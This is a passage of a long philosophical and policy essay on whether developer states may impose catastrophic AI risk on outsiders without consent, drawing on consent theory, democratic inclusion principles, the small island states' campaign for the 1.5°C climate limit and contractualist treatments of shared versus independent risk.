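In 2006 the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argued that informed consent cannot be extended to large groups. An engineer, unlike a surgeon, often cannot say exactly who the work will affect. Informed consent also gives each person a veto, which in a large group would block almost every project. If each resident of a town of 100,000 independently had only a one in 10,000 chance of refusing, the chance that they would all agree would be about one in 22,000. A majority vote avoids this difficulty, but Hansson did not think the result should be called informed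 consent. As Häggström quotes him, anything short of a veto "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

Hansson's most important objection to informed consent was that it only lets people accept or reject a plan that others have already made. He thought the public should take part earlier, while there is still time to develop alternatives. With AI, people who could only approve or refuse a finished model would have no say in whether the company built a narrower, safer one instead.

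In *Informed consent in the fields of medical and technological practice* (2006), Asveld argued that people often dispute the aim of a technology, whereas patients seldom dispute the aim of a treatment because nearly everyone wants to be healthy. Opponents of a new generation of mobile phone masts, for example, said that the old masts were good enough for messages and that the new ones were "nothing but games-antennas for addicted consumers". Asveld concluded that consent to technology needs a more extensive procedure than medical consent but should give each individual less power to decide the outcome.

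Giving everyone a veto would also be unfair to people who need what the project would produce. If one person in Ohio could stop an AI system that would have produced a malaria drug, people dying of malaria in Nairobi could complain that they had not consented to the refusal. This conflict rarely arises in medicine, because a patient who refuses an operation mostly affects herself.

Vetoes for groups are more practical. Swedish law lets a municipality veto a repository for spent nuclear fuel on its land, and Östhammar, which a nuclear waste company had chosen as its site, agreed to one in 2020. Three UN human rights bodies often call on states to respect free, prior and informed consent, a standard that protects indigenous peoples in particular when a project affects their land. But Haugen (2016), in *The Right to Veto or Emphasising Adequate Decision-Making Processes?*, asks whether this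 standard amounts to a veto or only requires a proper process. In both cases, the group is fairly easy to identify and the danger is mostly local. If Östhammar had refused, the company could have looked for another site. Moving frontier AI development to a willing town would not confine the risk of catastrophe to that town.

### Consent for the whole planet

Geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate to counter global warming, raises the problem of consent on the same scale as AI. One proposal is to spray sulphate particles into the stratosphere to reflect some sunlight back into space. This might cool the Earth but could also change rainfall in countries that had no part in the decision. The Oxford Principles, a British group's guidelines for this research, ask researchers to notify, consult and "ideally obtain the prior informed consent" of the people affected.

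Wong (2016), in *Consenting to Geoengineering*, shows why that ideal is difficult to meet. Nobody could ask every person on Earth, and many of those affected are not yet born. Consent must also be informed, but scientists are deeply uncertain about the effects. It must be voluntary too, but a person who says no would get the same altered climate as everyone else. Morrow, Kopp and Oppenheimer proposed informed consent for geoengineering research in 2009, but by 2013 they had given up this medical model and asked for political legitimacy instead.

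Wong distinguishes two reasons for wanting consent. Consent can make an institution's decisions legitimate, and it can justify putting a particular person in danger. A vote may achieve the first without the second. Someone who loses a fair vote on geoengineering may have to accept the decision as legitimate, but she has not agreed to any risk to herself. Wong also warns that requiring each person's explicit consent assumes a particular ideal of democracy, which is open to dispute.

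He considers two other kinds of consent, implied and hypothetical. Implied consent is what observers infer from people's behaviour, including their failure to object. David Hume gave the classic reply to arguments from implied consent in 1748. He compared a poor man who stays in his country to someone carried aboard a ship while asleep, who could leave only by jumping into the sea and drowning. Staying aboard does not show that the passenger accepts the captain's authority. Likewise, a student in Nairobi who uses an American chatbot may have agreed to the company's terms of service, but she would face the same risk of an AI catastrophe if she had never used it.

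Häggström applied the debate to AI in 2025. He imagines a taxi driver who wants to jump a gap in an opening drawbridge to save five minutes, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver asks his passengers first, whereas Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives his company may be risking. Häggström accepts that giving each of them a veto would stop technological progress, so he asks for "democratically legitimate collective consent" instead. That would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters knew a lot about it.

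The taxi example only partly supports this proposal. If two of the three passengers voted to jump, the third would still have a powerful objection. The driver's question is decent because any passenger can say no, and Häggström gives up that veto once the group is large. It is also unclear which elections would count. He wants regulation to begin in the United States, with binding international agreements soon after. An American election could make the first step legitimate for Americans, but it could not show that anyone in Peru had consented.

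### Whether people would have agreed

Hypothetical consent avoids the practical problems of asking everyone. On this view, a risk is acceptable if the people exposed to it would have agreed to it under suitable conditions, for example if they had known the facts. Fried's pool of normal risks is an argument of this kind, since nobody actually agreed to the pool. A defender of frontier AI could similarly argue that people in Lima would accept a very small risk in exchange for better medicines.

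The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected in the 1970s that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. If a woman would have sold her painting for $100 last week, that does not entitle anyone to take it today and leave $100. The claim that people would have agreed may still show that the terms are reasonable. But then the reasons for the terms justify them, and the imagined consent adds little. T. M. Scanlon, for example, bases his contractualism directly on whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle.

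Doctors rely on hypothetical consent when a patient arrives unconscious. They do what she would probably want because they cannot ask her and waiting could kill her, but they ask once she wakes up. A developer state may also have to guess what people not yet born would accept, but it can ask existing governments, such as Peru's. Nozick likewise thought that compensation could replace prior consent only where consent was impossible or very costly to obtain.

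Nozick's argument about price gives the exposed populations a further reason to object to hypothetical consent. Suppose they would have accepted the risk on some terms, such as guaranteed access to new medicines or inspectors of their own. If the developer states go ahead without asking, they may end up better off overall and still lose what they could have gained by bargaining. Nozick thought the best way to discover the price people would have agreed to was to let them negotiate it.

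### Who should have a say

If individual consent is impossible, the obvious substitute is a say in the decision. The all-affected principle holds that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Wong notes that the Oxford Principles rely on this principle.

In 2007 the political philosopher Robert Goodin showed that the principle of giving a say to everyone affected by a decision is harder to apply than it looks. Suppose a parliament must decide whether to license a dangerous system that would endanger everyone if licensed but nobody abroad if refused. Nobody can tell who is affected until after the vote. Goodin concluded that the principle has to include everyone whom a decision might affect. Since almost any decision might affect almost anyone, this would give nearly everyone in the world a vote on nearly everything.

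That result is absurd for most decisions, such as where to put a bus stop, but it is close to the truth for catastrophic AI risk, which does cover everyone. If everyone in the world had an equal vote, Americans would have about 4% of the votes, and Americans and Chinese together about a fifth. Goodin knew that a world electorate was unlikely, and he also considered limiting what a state may do to outsiders or making it compensate them. These options correspond to a risk limit and a remedy, so someone can start from the all-affected principle without demanding votes for foreigners.

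Nozick rejected the principle that people should have a say in any decision that deeply affects them. If four men propose to a woman, her choice affects all four deeply, but nobody thinks the five of them should vote on whom she marries. This is a good objection to the idea that being affected is always enough. But none of the suitors has a right to marry her, so her choice violates no right of theirs, whereas everyone has a right not to be killed. A narrower principle could give people a say only when a decision endangers something to which they have a right. That would exclude the suitors but still include people at risk from an AI catastrophe.

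The rival all-subjected principle gives a vote only to those who must obey the resulting law. Its supporters argue that because a state forces people to follow its laws, it owes a special justification to the people it can force. Under this principle, Californians should have a say in California's AI law, but people in Lima should not, because the law doesn't tell them to do anything. The principle fits existing elections much better than the all-affected principle does.

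Under the all-subjected principle, a company's accountant in San Francisco could vote on the rules for filing a safety report, while someone in Lima whom the system might kill could not. This is a strange result when lives are at stake. Supporters of the principle can reply that the person in Lima needs protection, which a good law could provide without giving her a vote. Developer states do, however, subject outsiders to their rules in one way. If a Peruvian broke into a data centre to shut down a system that she believed would kill her family, American courts would punish her. American law thus allows the company to impose the risk but forbids her to stop it. Still, this seems a weak basis for a vote, because the same law against breaking in would apply if the data centre held only films.

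In 2010 Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey proposed that people should have influence in proportion to what they have at stake. Suppose a plan would take 10 units of well-being from one person and give 4 to each of two others. With one vote each, the two win, although the group loses 2 units overall. If votes count in proportion to stakes, the plan loses by 10 to 8. As long as people vote for their own interests, weighting votes this way always selects whichever of two options has the larger total benefit.

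An AI catastrophe could kill everyone, but whether proportionality gives everyone equal influence depends on how stakes are measured. If the risk of death is one in a million and a life is valued at $10 million, each person's expected loss is $10. An investor who expects to make $10,000 from the system then has 1,000 times as much at stake, so proportional influence would give the most say to the people who profit most. If stakes are instead measured by the worst that could happen to each person, everyone has much the same stake, but a tiny risk counts as much as a large one. Proportionality therefore does not settle how to weigh a small chance of death against a likely profit, which is the main point in dispute.

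### Voters in developer states did not agree either

Nobody asked people in Ohio whether they accepted the risk of an AI catastrophe. A single vote among more than 200 million almost never decides an election, and American children and foreign residents cannot vote for Congress. If imposing the risk is wrong because people did not consent to it, most people in the developer states have the same complaint as people in Lima, Peru. This is a serious problem for any argument that lack of consent alone gives people outside those states a special claim.

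However, a vote can be valuable without being consent. Voters in Ohio can help replace the people who make AI law, so candidates have a reason to care what they think. They can also lobby their representatives and challenge the government in court. Someone in Lima has none of these means of influencing American law. In Wong's terms, neither the Ohioan nor the Peruvian has agreed to the risk itself, but only the Ohioan has a recognised place in the institution that permits it. Both can complain about the decision, but the Peruvian can also complain that she had no part in making it.

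This exclusion matters even when the risk is the same for everyone. Suppose an AI system would bring the average American $1,000 a year in benefits and the average Kenyan $20, and both value their own lives at $10 million. The American gains on balance if the system's risk of killing them is below one in 10,000 a year, but the Kenyan gains only if it is below one in 500,000. American voters acting rationally in their own interest would therefore accept a risk limit 50 times too high for Kenyans. If the benefits were equal, excluding Kenyans from the vote would matter less, because the same limit would suit both.

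Outsiders can object to being dominated regardless of how the benefits of AI are distributed. Philosophers in the republican tradition, above all Philip Pettit, hold that a person is unfree when someone else has unchecked power to interfere with her. A slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could change his mind at any time. Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022), in *Dominating Risk Impositions*, apply this idea to the ethics of risk. Applied to AI, it means that people in Nairobi have a complaint even if the US government sets a strict risk limit, because it could relax the limit next year without asking them.

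Domination also helps explain why driving is different. A driver has the power to kill pedestrians, but traffic law restrains him, and in a democracy the pedestrians helped make that law. Without a shared law, they would have to rely on his goodwill. This explanation resembles Thomson's view of the log on the highway, but adds the condition that those who bear the risk should have some control over the rules.

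On this argument, people in the states that take the risk can be dominated too. Residents of China cannot vote out their government, so it may dominate them as much as it does Kenyans. Americans and Chinese people are each outsiders when a company in the other country takes the risk, but their governments can threaten or bargain with each other, whereas Kenya's has little to offer or withhold. An American company can also dominate American voters if Congress leaves it unregulated, although those voters have a way to change that.

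Giving foreigners a vote is one way to end domination. Another is a treaty that sets a risk limit, if independent inspectors can enforce it and no developer state can change it alone.

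## Climate emissions and the states most exposed to them, 1990 to 2026

In the Paris Agreement of 2015, nearly every state agreed to keep global warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to try to keep it to 1.5°C, though the agreement has no inspectors or penalties to enforce these limits. Small island states had demanded the lower limit for seven years. They have contributed very little to warming, but rising seas may make some of them uninhabitable. No other group of states has come so close to setting a numerical limit on a risk that others impose on them.

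### Who emitted and who is in danger

Much of the carbon dioxide from burning fuel stays in the air for centuries, so today's warming depends on everything people have emitted since the industrial revolution. The Global Carbon Project, a network of scientists, adds up each country's emissions. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, has done the same for small island states as a group.

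| | Share of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and industry since 1850 | Share of world population today |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 24% | 4% |
| European Union | 17% | 6% |
| China | 15% | 17% |
| India | 3% | 18% |
| Small island developing states | 0.5% | just under 1% |

Counting the carbon dioxide released by clearing forests lowers the American share of emissions to about a fifth. Per head of today's population, the United States has emitted about six times the world average, and the islands a little over half the average. India has emitted about a sixth of the average, so low emissions alone do not set the islands apart.

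Small island states are highly exposed to rising seas. About 80% of the Maldives lies less than a metre above the sea. The UN Environment Programme expects the sea to rise by 5 to 10 centimetres by 2050, which would double flooding across the Indian Ocean and tropical Pacific, according to Health Policy Watch's *World Has Missed 1.5C Warming Target, UN Declares*. Salt water also ruins wells long before it covers a village. Poor countries with more land face large losses too. Prothom Alo's *Bangladesh secured only $62.9m in climate grants at COP31* cites a World Bank estimate that climate impacts cost Bangladesh $15.2 billion a year.

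Money cannot replace everything that rising seas put at risk. Before the Paris talks, Ahmed Sareer, the Maldives' ambassador to the UN, told The Washington Post that his country had more than 3,000 years of history, and that if the sea rose high enough it would wipe out the country's culture and language along with the islands.

### Subsistence and luxury emissions

A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage in the Maldives whatever the reason for emitting it. In 1993 the American philosopher Henry Shue argued that the reason still matters. He distinguished subsistence emissions, which people cannot avoid in meeting basic needs, from luxury emissions, which they could give up without serious hardship. Subsistence emissions include the methane, another greenhouse gas, from a flooded field where a family grows rice it would go hungry without. Luxury emissions include those from a flight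 abroad for a weekend's skiing.

Many economists advised governments to cut emissions wherever it cost least. Suppose a farmer can prevent a tonne of emissions by giving up rice worth $20, and a skier can prevent a tonne by giving up flights worth $100 to him. The farmer would cut first under this advice, because poor people have little money and so their necessities have a low price. Shue thought it unfair to make some people give up necessities so that others could keep luxuries. He wanted everyone to have a minimum emissions allowance that nobody could buy from them, even if countries traded the rest.

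Some emissions are hard to classify as either luxury or subsistence. A car may be a luxury in Paris and the only way to reach a hospital in rural Kenya. Subsistence emissions also depend on technology, because people need energy, and cheap solar panels can supply it without emissions. Shue himself made this point in later work.

Still, his distinction is useful for judging an imposed risk. The islanders can reasonably ask the skier to stop, because he would lose little compared with what they may lose, but asking the rice farmer to stop would expose her to a danger as serious as their own. Comparing total benefits with total harms hides this difference, since a million weekend flights may be worth more money than a village's food.

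The distinction also explains why some developing countries did not want the strictest possible limit on warming. A lower limit leaves less room for emissions, and the governments of China and India feared it would restrict them while hundreds of millions of their citizens were still poor.

### How the island states changed the number

The island states formed an alliance, AOSIS, in 1990, and according to Bolon's *1.5 to Stay Alive*, they played a large part in establishing the UN climate convention two years later. The convention committed governments to preventing "dangerous" interference with the climate but did not give a temperature at which the danger began.

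The Narwhal's *Global Leaders Fight for New 1.5 Degrees Warming Target at COP21* (2015) traces the popularity of a 2°C limit to a 1990 study by the Stockholm Environment Institute. That study described two limits, with rapid and unpredictable damage to ecosystems possible beyond 1°C and a quickly rising risk of grave damage expected beyond 2°C. European governments adopted the higher limit in 1996. People who did not live on atolls first made this political judgement about how much damage to accept.

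In 2008 the Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS) commissioned scientists to help it decide whether to ask for a goal stricter than 2°C, according to Climate Home News' *A brief history of the 1.5C target*. That December it took the slogan "1.5 to survive" to the climate talks in Poznań, Poland. It argued that 2°C of warming would eventually raise the sea too far for low-lying islands and kill most of the coral reefs that protect their shores and feed their people. Warming that large countries could adapt to might therefore destroy some small ones.

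By the Copenhagen summit of December 2009, more than 100 vulnerable countries supported the 1.5°C limit, according to The Conversation. Tillman Thomas, the prime minister of Grenada, spoke for the Alliance of Small Island States two days before the summit ended and asked the other leaders to protect low-lying islands from being "swept away". But a small group led by the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa drafted the final accord, which set a goal of 2°C. The journalist Mark Lynas, who attended with the Maldivian delegation, reported that a Chinese negotiator tried to remove 1.5°C from the text. Mohamed Nasheed, the president of the Maldives, asked how anyone could expect his country to go extinct.

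Delegates kept the figure only as part of a promised review. Climate Central reported that they agreed to complete a study by 2015 comparing the two goals, which gave the islands time to gather evidence and an official occasion to reopen the question. When the experts reported in 2015, they advised governments to treat 2°C as a line to defend, not a safe level of warming, and said less warming would be better.

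The Paris summit opened at the end of that November. The 44 AOSIS members and other vulnerable countries declared that 2°C of warming would "seal the fate" of hundreds of millions of people, according to BusinessGreen's *Paris climate talks*. Halfway through the summit, The Conversation counted 114 governments in favour of the lower limit of 1.5°C. Saudi Arabia objected most strongly. Tony de Brum, the foreign minister of the Marshall Islands, had meanwhile assembled a group of rich and poor countries that became known as the High Ambition Coalition. It included the European Union, and the United States and Brazil joined before the talks ended. In Backchannel's *Why 1.5C matters*, an unnamed negotiator also credits strong support from the French government, which chaired the talks.

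Under the Paris Agreement, states aim to hold warming to "well below 2°C" while "pursuing efforts" to limit it to 1.5°C. The small island states did not get 1.5°C as a firm ceiling, but the phrase "well below" also tightened the old goal. Benjamin and Thomas (2019) note in *1.5 To Stay Alive?* that the result surprised many observers, even though the Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS) had fought for it for years.

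Several things helped the islands besides the strength of their case. UN climate decisions require consensus, so a bloc of 44 states could hold up an agreement that larger powers badly wanted. The 1.5°C goal also required little of the larger powers at the time, because each government writes its own national pledge and the treaty doesn't oblige any particular state to make the cuts needed to meet the goal. In return, the United States also obtained a statement that the agreement's article on climate damage created no liability.

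But the 1.5°C goal had consequences that some of its opponents probably did not expect. The Paris summit asked the IPCC for a report on 1.5°C of warming, which came out in 2018. The IPCC found that 2°C would destroy more than 99% of warm-water coral reefs, compared with 70 to 90% at 1.5°C. It also calculated that keeping warming to 1.5°C would mean cutting net carbon dioxide emissions to zero by about 2050. Many governments and companies then adopted that date as a target.

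### Where warming and pledges stand

The world has warmed by about 1.4°C, according to NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century*. In October 2026, UNEP concluded that countries could no longer avoid substantially exceeding 1.5°C. Even in the best case it considered, warming would reach 1.7 to 1.8°C around the middle of the century before falling, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026).

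| If countries | Warming in 2100 |
|---|---|
| Continue current policies | 2.8°C, and still rising |
| Carry out their latest pledges in full | 2.6°C |
| Also meet their longer-term net-zero targets | 2.1°C |
| Cut emissions as fast as UNEP thinks possible | About a 50% chance of 1.5°C or less |

The fastest path requires emissions to fall 45% between 2025 and 2035, but current pledges would cut them by only 11 to 15% even if every government keeps them. The path also requires removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air and storing it permanently, which is equal to roughly eight years of emissions. UNEP doubts that this is possible on such a scale. An atoll that loses its fresh water or its reef at 1.8°C of warming may not get them back when the temperature falls.

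This is much less than the 3 to 3.5°C of warming UNEP expected at the time of the Paris summit. UNEP credits the agreement with part of the improvement, although solar and wind power also became cheaper and spread faster than forecasters had predicted. It is harder to say how much the lower limit contributed, because the world might have made similar progress under a 2°C goal. But in 2008 the islands asked for a limit the world would keep to, and the world will exceed it.

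Projected warming has recently risen slightly. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* projected 2.3 to 2.5°C of warming if countries fully implemented their pledges. NDTV attributes the increase in the 2026 report to higher estimates of past emissions and to the withdrawal of the United States, whose pledge UNEP no longer counts. The treaty's limit is weak if the United States, the largest historical emitter, can leave.

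The consensus rule that helped the islands in Paris has since also made agreement harder. At the COP31 summit in Antalya in November 2026, the Turkish and Australian hosts proposed a text that acknowledged the coming overshoot but did not mention fossil fuels. The European Union, Panama and the Marshall Islands were among those who rejected it, according to Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026). Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the European Union and report that many developing countries would have accepted the text despite its weaknesses. Exposed states therefore do not always want the same thing, and although they can block a text, they cannot stop emissions by doing so.

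### Money for the damage

Loss and damage, in UN climate talks, means harm that countries have not avoided by cutting emissions or by adapting. Island states had been asking for a scheme to pay for it since 1991, when Vanuatu proposed that rich countries finance an insurance pool against sea-level rise. The Paris Agreement has an article on loss and damage, but the decision that accompanied the agreement says, at the insistence of the United States and other rich countries, that the article "does not involve or provide a basis for any liability or compensation". When they joined the agreement, several island states, including Nauru and Tuvalu, declared that they were giving up no rights under general international law.

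Governments agreed to create a fund for loss and damage only in 2022. CNA's *UN climate disaster fund moves to provide US$20 million in aid* says the fund grew out of calls for "climate reparations", which were never paid. Contributions are voluntary, and vulnerable countries whose applications succeed receive money without anyone admitting fault.

By March 2026, 27 countries had pledged $822 million to the UN's Loss and Damage Fund, according to Hindustan Times' *In a first, UN's Loss and Damage Fund sets aside $21.6 million*. The United Arab Emirates pledged the most, $100 million. The United States pledged $17.5 million in 2023, about 2% of the total, and left the fund's board in 2025. In 2018 the economists Anil Markandya and Mikel González-Eguino estimated that loss and damage in developing countries would cost between $290 billion and $580 billion a year by 2030. Such estimates are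 very uncertain, and nobody proposed that this one fund should meet the whole cost. But even at the lower figure, all the pledges would cover about one day of loss and damage.

The loss and damage fund has also been slow to pay. AFP's *After Nepal floods, loss and damage fund seeks way forward* (2026) reports that countries submitted 176 requests totaling $2.8 billion in 2026, and that the fund had paid out nothing by the Antalya summit. Its board had found projects in four countries ready for approval but postponed the first awards, worth $92 million, until December.

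In August 2026 a flood in Nepal tested whether the fund could act faster. A collapse of ice and rock in the Himalayas caused the flood, which killed more than 1,400 people and left over 5,000 missing. Early studies found that warming had probably weakened the glacier, according to Grist's *Nepal hoped for flood aid at COP31. It got nothing*. In October the fund set aside $20 million, the most a country can request for one project, but Nepal still had to submit a full proposal before it could receive the money. The Nepalese government expected rebuilding to cost $4.78 billion, or about 10% of the country's yearly income, so the $20 million would pay for about 0.4% of the work.

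### The International Court's opinion of 2025

Exposed states also went to court. In 2019 a group of law students from the Pacific began campaigning to bring climate change before the International Court of Justice. Vanuatu took up the campaign, and in 2023 the UN General Assembly asked the Court what states must do to protect the climate and what legal consequences they face if they fail. The judges answered unanimously on 23 July 2025.

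The International Court of Justice held that every state has a duty under customary law to prevent significant harm to the climate. UNRIC's *Climate* says the duty applies whether or not a state belongs to the climate treaties, so the United States remained bound by it after leaving the Paris Agreement. Some large emitters had argued that those treaties took precedence over the general rules, but IISD's *International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on the Obligations of States* (2025) reports that the Court rejected this argument, both for the duties themselves and for the consequences of a breach. The statement about liability in the Paris decision therefore doesn't protect an emitter from a claim under general law.

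As in the 2001 articles on prevention, the duty requires due diligence, so a state does not breach it merely because the planet warms. The Court called this standard stringent because the danger is so serious. It also limited states' freedom to set their own pledges. Each pledge must be as ambitious as possible, and together the pledges must be capable of meeting the temperature goal. According to IISD's *ICJ Sets Legal Benchmark for Climate Action*, the judges treated 1.5°C as the agreed primary goal, although they noted that even this level was not safe. The commitment to "pursuing efforts" toward that goal thus became part of the test for due diligence.

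A state may also breach its obligations by failing to regulate private actors adequately, according to Clifford Chance's *The ICJ clarifies the legal duty of States to safeguard the climate* (2025). The Court gave fossil fuel exploration licences and subsidies as examples of what could put a state in breach.

The emitters' strongest defence was that greenhouse gases from every country mix in the air, so nobody can trace a flooded house in Vanuatu to a power station in Ohio. The International Court of Justice replied that a state can breach its duty of care even if nobody proves damage. A country that asks for reparation, however, must prove damage and show a sufficiently direct and certain link between the breach and its loss. The Court divided this into two questions: whether climate change caused the event or made it worse, and how much of the damage a particular state is responsible for.

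Suppose a cyclone does $1 billion of damage in Vanuatu, and scientists attribute a tenth of it to warming. If one state's unlawful emissions caused 5% of the warming, a court might award $5 million. The Court did not endorse any such formula, and deciding which emissions were unlawful would be very difficult in practice. Much of the American share dates from before governments understood the danger, and the Court left future cases to decide which emissions broke a duty that existed at the time. A country responsible for a quarter of historical emissions could therefore owe far less than a quarter of the damage.

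The Court also held that states owe the duty to the international community as a whole, as Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict* explains. Any state, injured or not, can therefore demand that another stop breaching the duty, but only injured states can claim reparation for themselves.

Advisory opinions do not bind anyone, so Vanuatu asked the General Assembly to act on this one. On 20 May 2026 the Assembly welcomed the opinion by 141 votes to eight, with 28 abstentions. allAfrica lists the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Iran among the opponents. The Assembly called on states to comply with their obligations and repeated that a state in breach may have to pay full reparation. Vanuatu's draft had also proposed an international register of climate damage to collect evidence for claims, but TAG24's *UN General Assembly passes resolution reinforcing nations' climate change obligations*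 reports that this was dropped during negotiations. Courts in several countries have begun to cite the opinion, but diplomats have found it less useful. The Indian Express' *US, Russia vote against climate resolution on greenhouse emissions at UN* reports that Saudi Arabia called any mention of it a "red, red line" at the 2025 climate summit.

### How AI differs

António Guterres has compared AI with climate change. In both cases a few states create much of a danger that everyone faces, but with AI the number of states is much smaller. The G20 countries produce about three-quarters of greenhouse gas emissions, and every person on Earth contributes at least a little. The United States and China have about 90% of the known capacity of the largest AI computing clusters. A court could therefore more easily decide whose model had caused a catastrophe, if it could obtain the evidence, and far fewer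 governments would need to agree on a limit. But those two governments could also write the rules without inviting anyone else, whereas the island states had influence at the Paris climate talks because the larger powers wanted an agreement that included them.

Climate change is also gradual and easy to observe. Scientists anywhere can measure the temperature, and each hot year has added to the evidence. By the time AOSIS asked for a 1.5°C limit, islanders could already see the sea advancing. A sudden AI catastrophe might give no such warning, and a review after the first one could come too late. Governments can at least try to bring the temperature back down after passing 1.5°C, but they could not undo an AI catastrophe that killed a million people.

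Because of this difference, thermometers can show whether the world has kept to 1.5°C, but no instrument can show whether a developer has kept to a risk limit. The islands changed the temperature goal, but the Paris Agreement does not state how certain countries must be of meeting it. Scientists have had to choose the odds themselves, and UNEP's best path gives only an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100.

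Shue proposed in 2010 that a danger can require action even when nobody knows its probability, if it meets three criteria. The possible loss must be massive, people must understand how it could happen and see the conditions for it building up, and preventing it must not require giving up too much. Well-tested physics shows that climate change meets the second criterion. AI meets it less clearly, because no comparable theory links today's systems to a catastrophe. The third is also harder to judge for AI, because giving up a future system could mean giving up benefits that nobody can yet list.

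His distinction between subsistence and luxury is also hard to apply to AI. A government can tax flights and exempt rice fields, because each tonne of emissions has its own source and purpose. The same frontier model may help a clinic in Nairobi and write advertisements in New York, and much of the danger comes from building it. People in Nairobi can still ask whether the clinic needs the newest model. If an older, safer one would serve it nearly as well, the extra risk is taken mainly for things that others could do without.

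## Whether a risk can be justified to each person who bears it, 1998 to 2026

Shue weighed the skier's loss against the islanders'. Comparisons of this kind are the basis of contractualism, the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon's general theory of what people owe one another. He gave its fullest version in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). On this theory, an act is wrong if any set of rules that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it.

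Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, explains two conditions on reasonable objections. People may object only on their own behalf, so they cannot add their complaints together. A person's objection also fails if every alternative would burden somebody else much more. Suppose that killing one man would spare ten million people some slight discomfort. A contractualist compares the man's death with each other person's discomfort separately, so his burden is always heavier, whereas someone who adds up harms might conclude that the total discomfort outweighs his death. Similarly, a woman in Lima could reject an AI system that would kill her, even if small benefits to billions of other people added up to more than her loss.

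### Prospects or losses

An AI system that only puts a person at risk is harder to judge, because contractualists disagree about whether to weigh her small chance of dying or the full loss suffered by whoever dies.

Endörfer discusses a farmer called Jeb, who lives under a flight path and never flies. Each of the ten million people in Jeb's position has a one in a million chance of being hit by falling aircraft parts over a lifetime, so about ten of them will probably be injured. On the ex ante reading of contractualism, people judge a rule by their prospects beforehand. Jeb can object only to a one in a million chance of injury, and passengers would lose more than that if nobody could fly, so air travel is permissible. On the ex post reading, people judge a rule by the losses someone can expect to suffer under it. Someone will lose an arm, which is worse than missing a flight, so air travel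 is wrong unless something makes up for the injury. Scanlon originally defended an ex post version, as Suikkanen notes in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* (2019).

The philosopher Johann Frick made an influential case for the ex ante reading in *Contractualism and social risk* (2015). In one of its examples, a virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine would save them all but leave each with a permanent limp. Another would give each child a 99.9% chance of complete protection but otherwise fail, so about 1,000 children would die. Many loving parents would choose the second vaccine for their own child. If that choice is right for each child, it is hard to see why it would be wrong for all of them. Yet on the ex post reading, a child who dies after receiving the second vaccine has a stronger complaint than any child left with a limp by the first.

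The vaccine example is persuasive partly because every child gains from the gamble. Jeb gains nothing from air travel, so his interests conflict with the passengers' from the start. Whether people in Nairobi are more like the children or Jeb depends on what they would gain from frontier AI.

The usual objection to the ex post reading is that almost any useful activity will eventually injure someone if enough people do it. Endörfer replies that a victim's full loss should count only when the harm is foreseeable. Deaths are foreseeable when millions of people drive in a large country, but not when one careful driver makes a trip.

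Even the more permissive ex ante reading does not allow developers to take needless risks. Endörfer cites the philosopher Yunmeng Cai, who argues that people can reasonably reject a risk if a smaller one would bring a similar benefit. If six more months of testing would halve the danger of a model and its users would lose little by waiting, the woman in Lima can reject a rule that lets the company skip the tests.

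### The same expected deaths in two cases

The two readings differ in an unexpected way when a risk covers everyone. In case A, each of 8 billion people faces an independent one-in-a-million risk of death. In case B, there is a one-in-a-million chance that all 8 billion die together.

| | Case A: independent risks | Case B: one shared risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's risk of death | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
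| Expected deaths | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Chance that anyone dies | Practically 100% | 1 in a million |
| Likely number of deaths | Between 7,700 and 8,300 | None |
| Worst realistic outcome | Slightly more than 8,300 deaths | 8 billion deaths |

If the linear assumption about radiation is right, fallout from nuclear tests resembles case A, because its victims are scattered and their number is fairly predictable. Human extinction caused by AI would resemble case B. Many other AI catastrophes fall between the two. For example, an engineered virus might kill a tenth of humanity. People's risks would be correlated, but most people would survive.

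On the ex ante reading, cases A and B are equally acceptable or unacceptable, because each person has the same prospects in both. If the benefits justify a one in a million risk to each person, it makes no difference whether the deaths would come separately or all at once.

On the ex post reading, case A is much harder to justify. About 8,000 people are certain to die, and each has a full complaint against dying. In case B, probably nobody will die, so each person's complaint must be discounted for the low probability of death. Without some such discount, a doctor could not justifiably treat a migraine if the treatment had a one in 100 billion chance of killing a stranger.

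Endörfer gives two tests for foreseeable harm, which give different results in case B. Under the first, a harm is foreseeable if each of *n* people has roughly a 1/*n* chance of suffering it. Death in case B would count, because a one in a million risk is far above one in 8 billion. Under the second, the chance that at least one person suffers the harm must be close to 100%. That chance is one in a million in case B, so death would not count. Endörfer presents the tests as equivalent, which is roughly right for independent risks but wrong for correlated ones. He sets a threshold because below it nobody has enough reason to expect a victim, and this supports the second test.

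An ex post contractualist who uses that test would forbid case A and might allow case B. A government could then make a forbidden activity permissible by restructuring the risk so that either everyone dies or no one does. That is hard to accept, and it suggests that if extinction is worse than scattered deaths, the reason must be something other than individuals' complaints about their own deaths.

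A one in a million chance of death may also understate how hard the risk is to justify. Contractualists judge general rules, so they must count every risk that a rule would permit. If ten companies each imposed a one in a million risk per year, someone who lived under the rule for 80 years would face a total risk of about one in 1,250. Many experts also think the danger from AI is far greater. A 1% chance of death is 10,000 times Jeb's risk, and few benefits short of saving her own life would compensate the woman in Lima for it, so she would have a serious complaint on either reading.

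### What else could make extinction worse

The most obvious difference between the cases is that humanity has a future after case A. But it is unclear who could complain on behalf of people who will never exist. Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, considers four reasons extinction might be wrong. It would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and cause them psychological trauma. She argues that a contractualist can accept only the last two, which concern people who exist.

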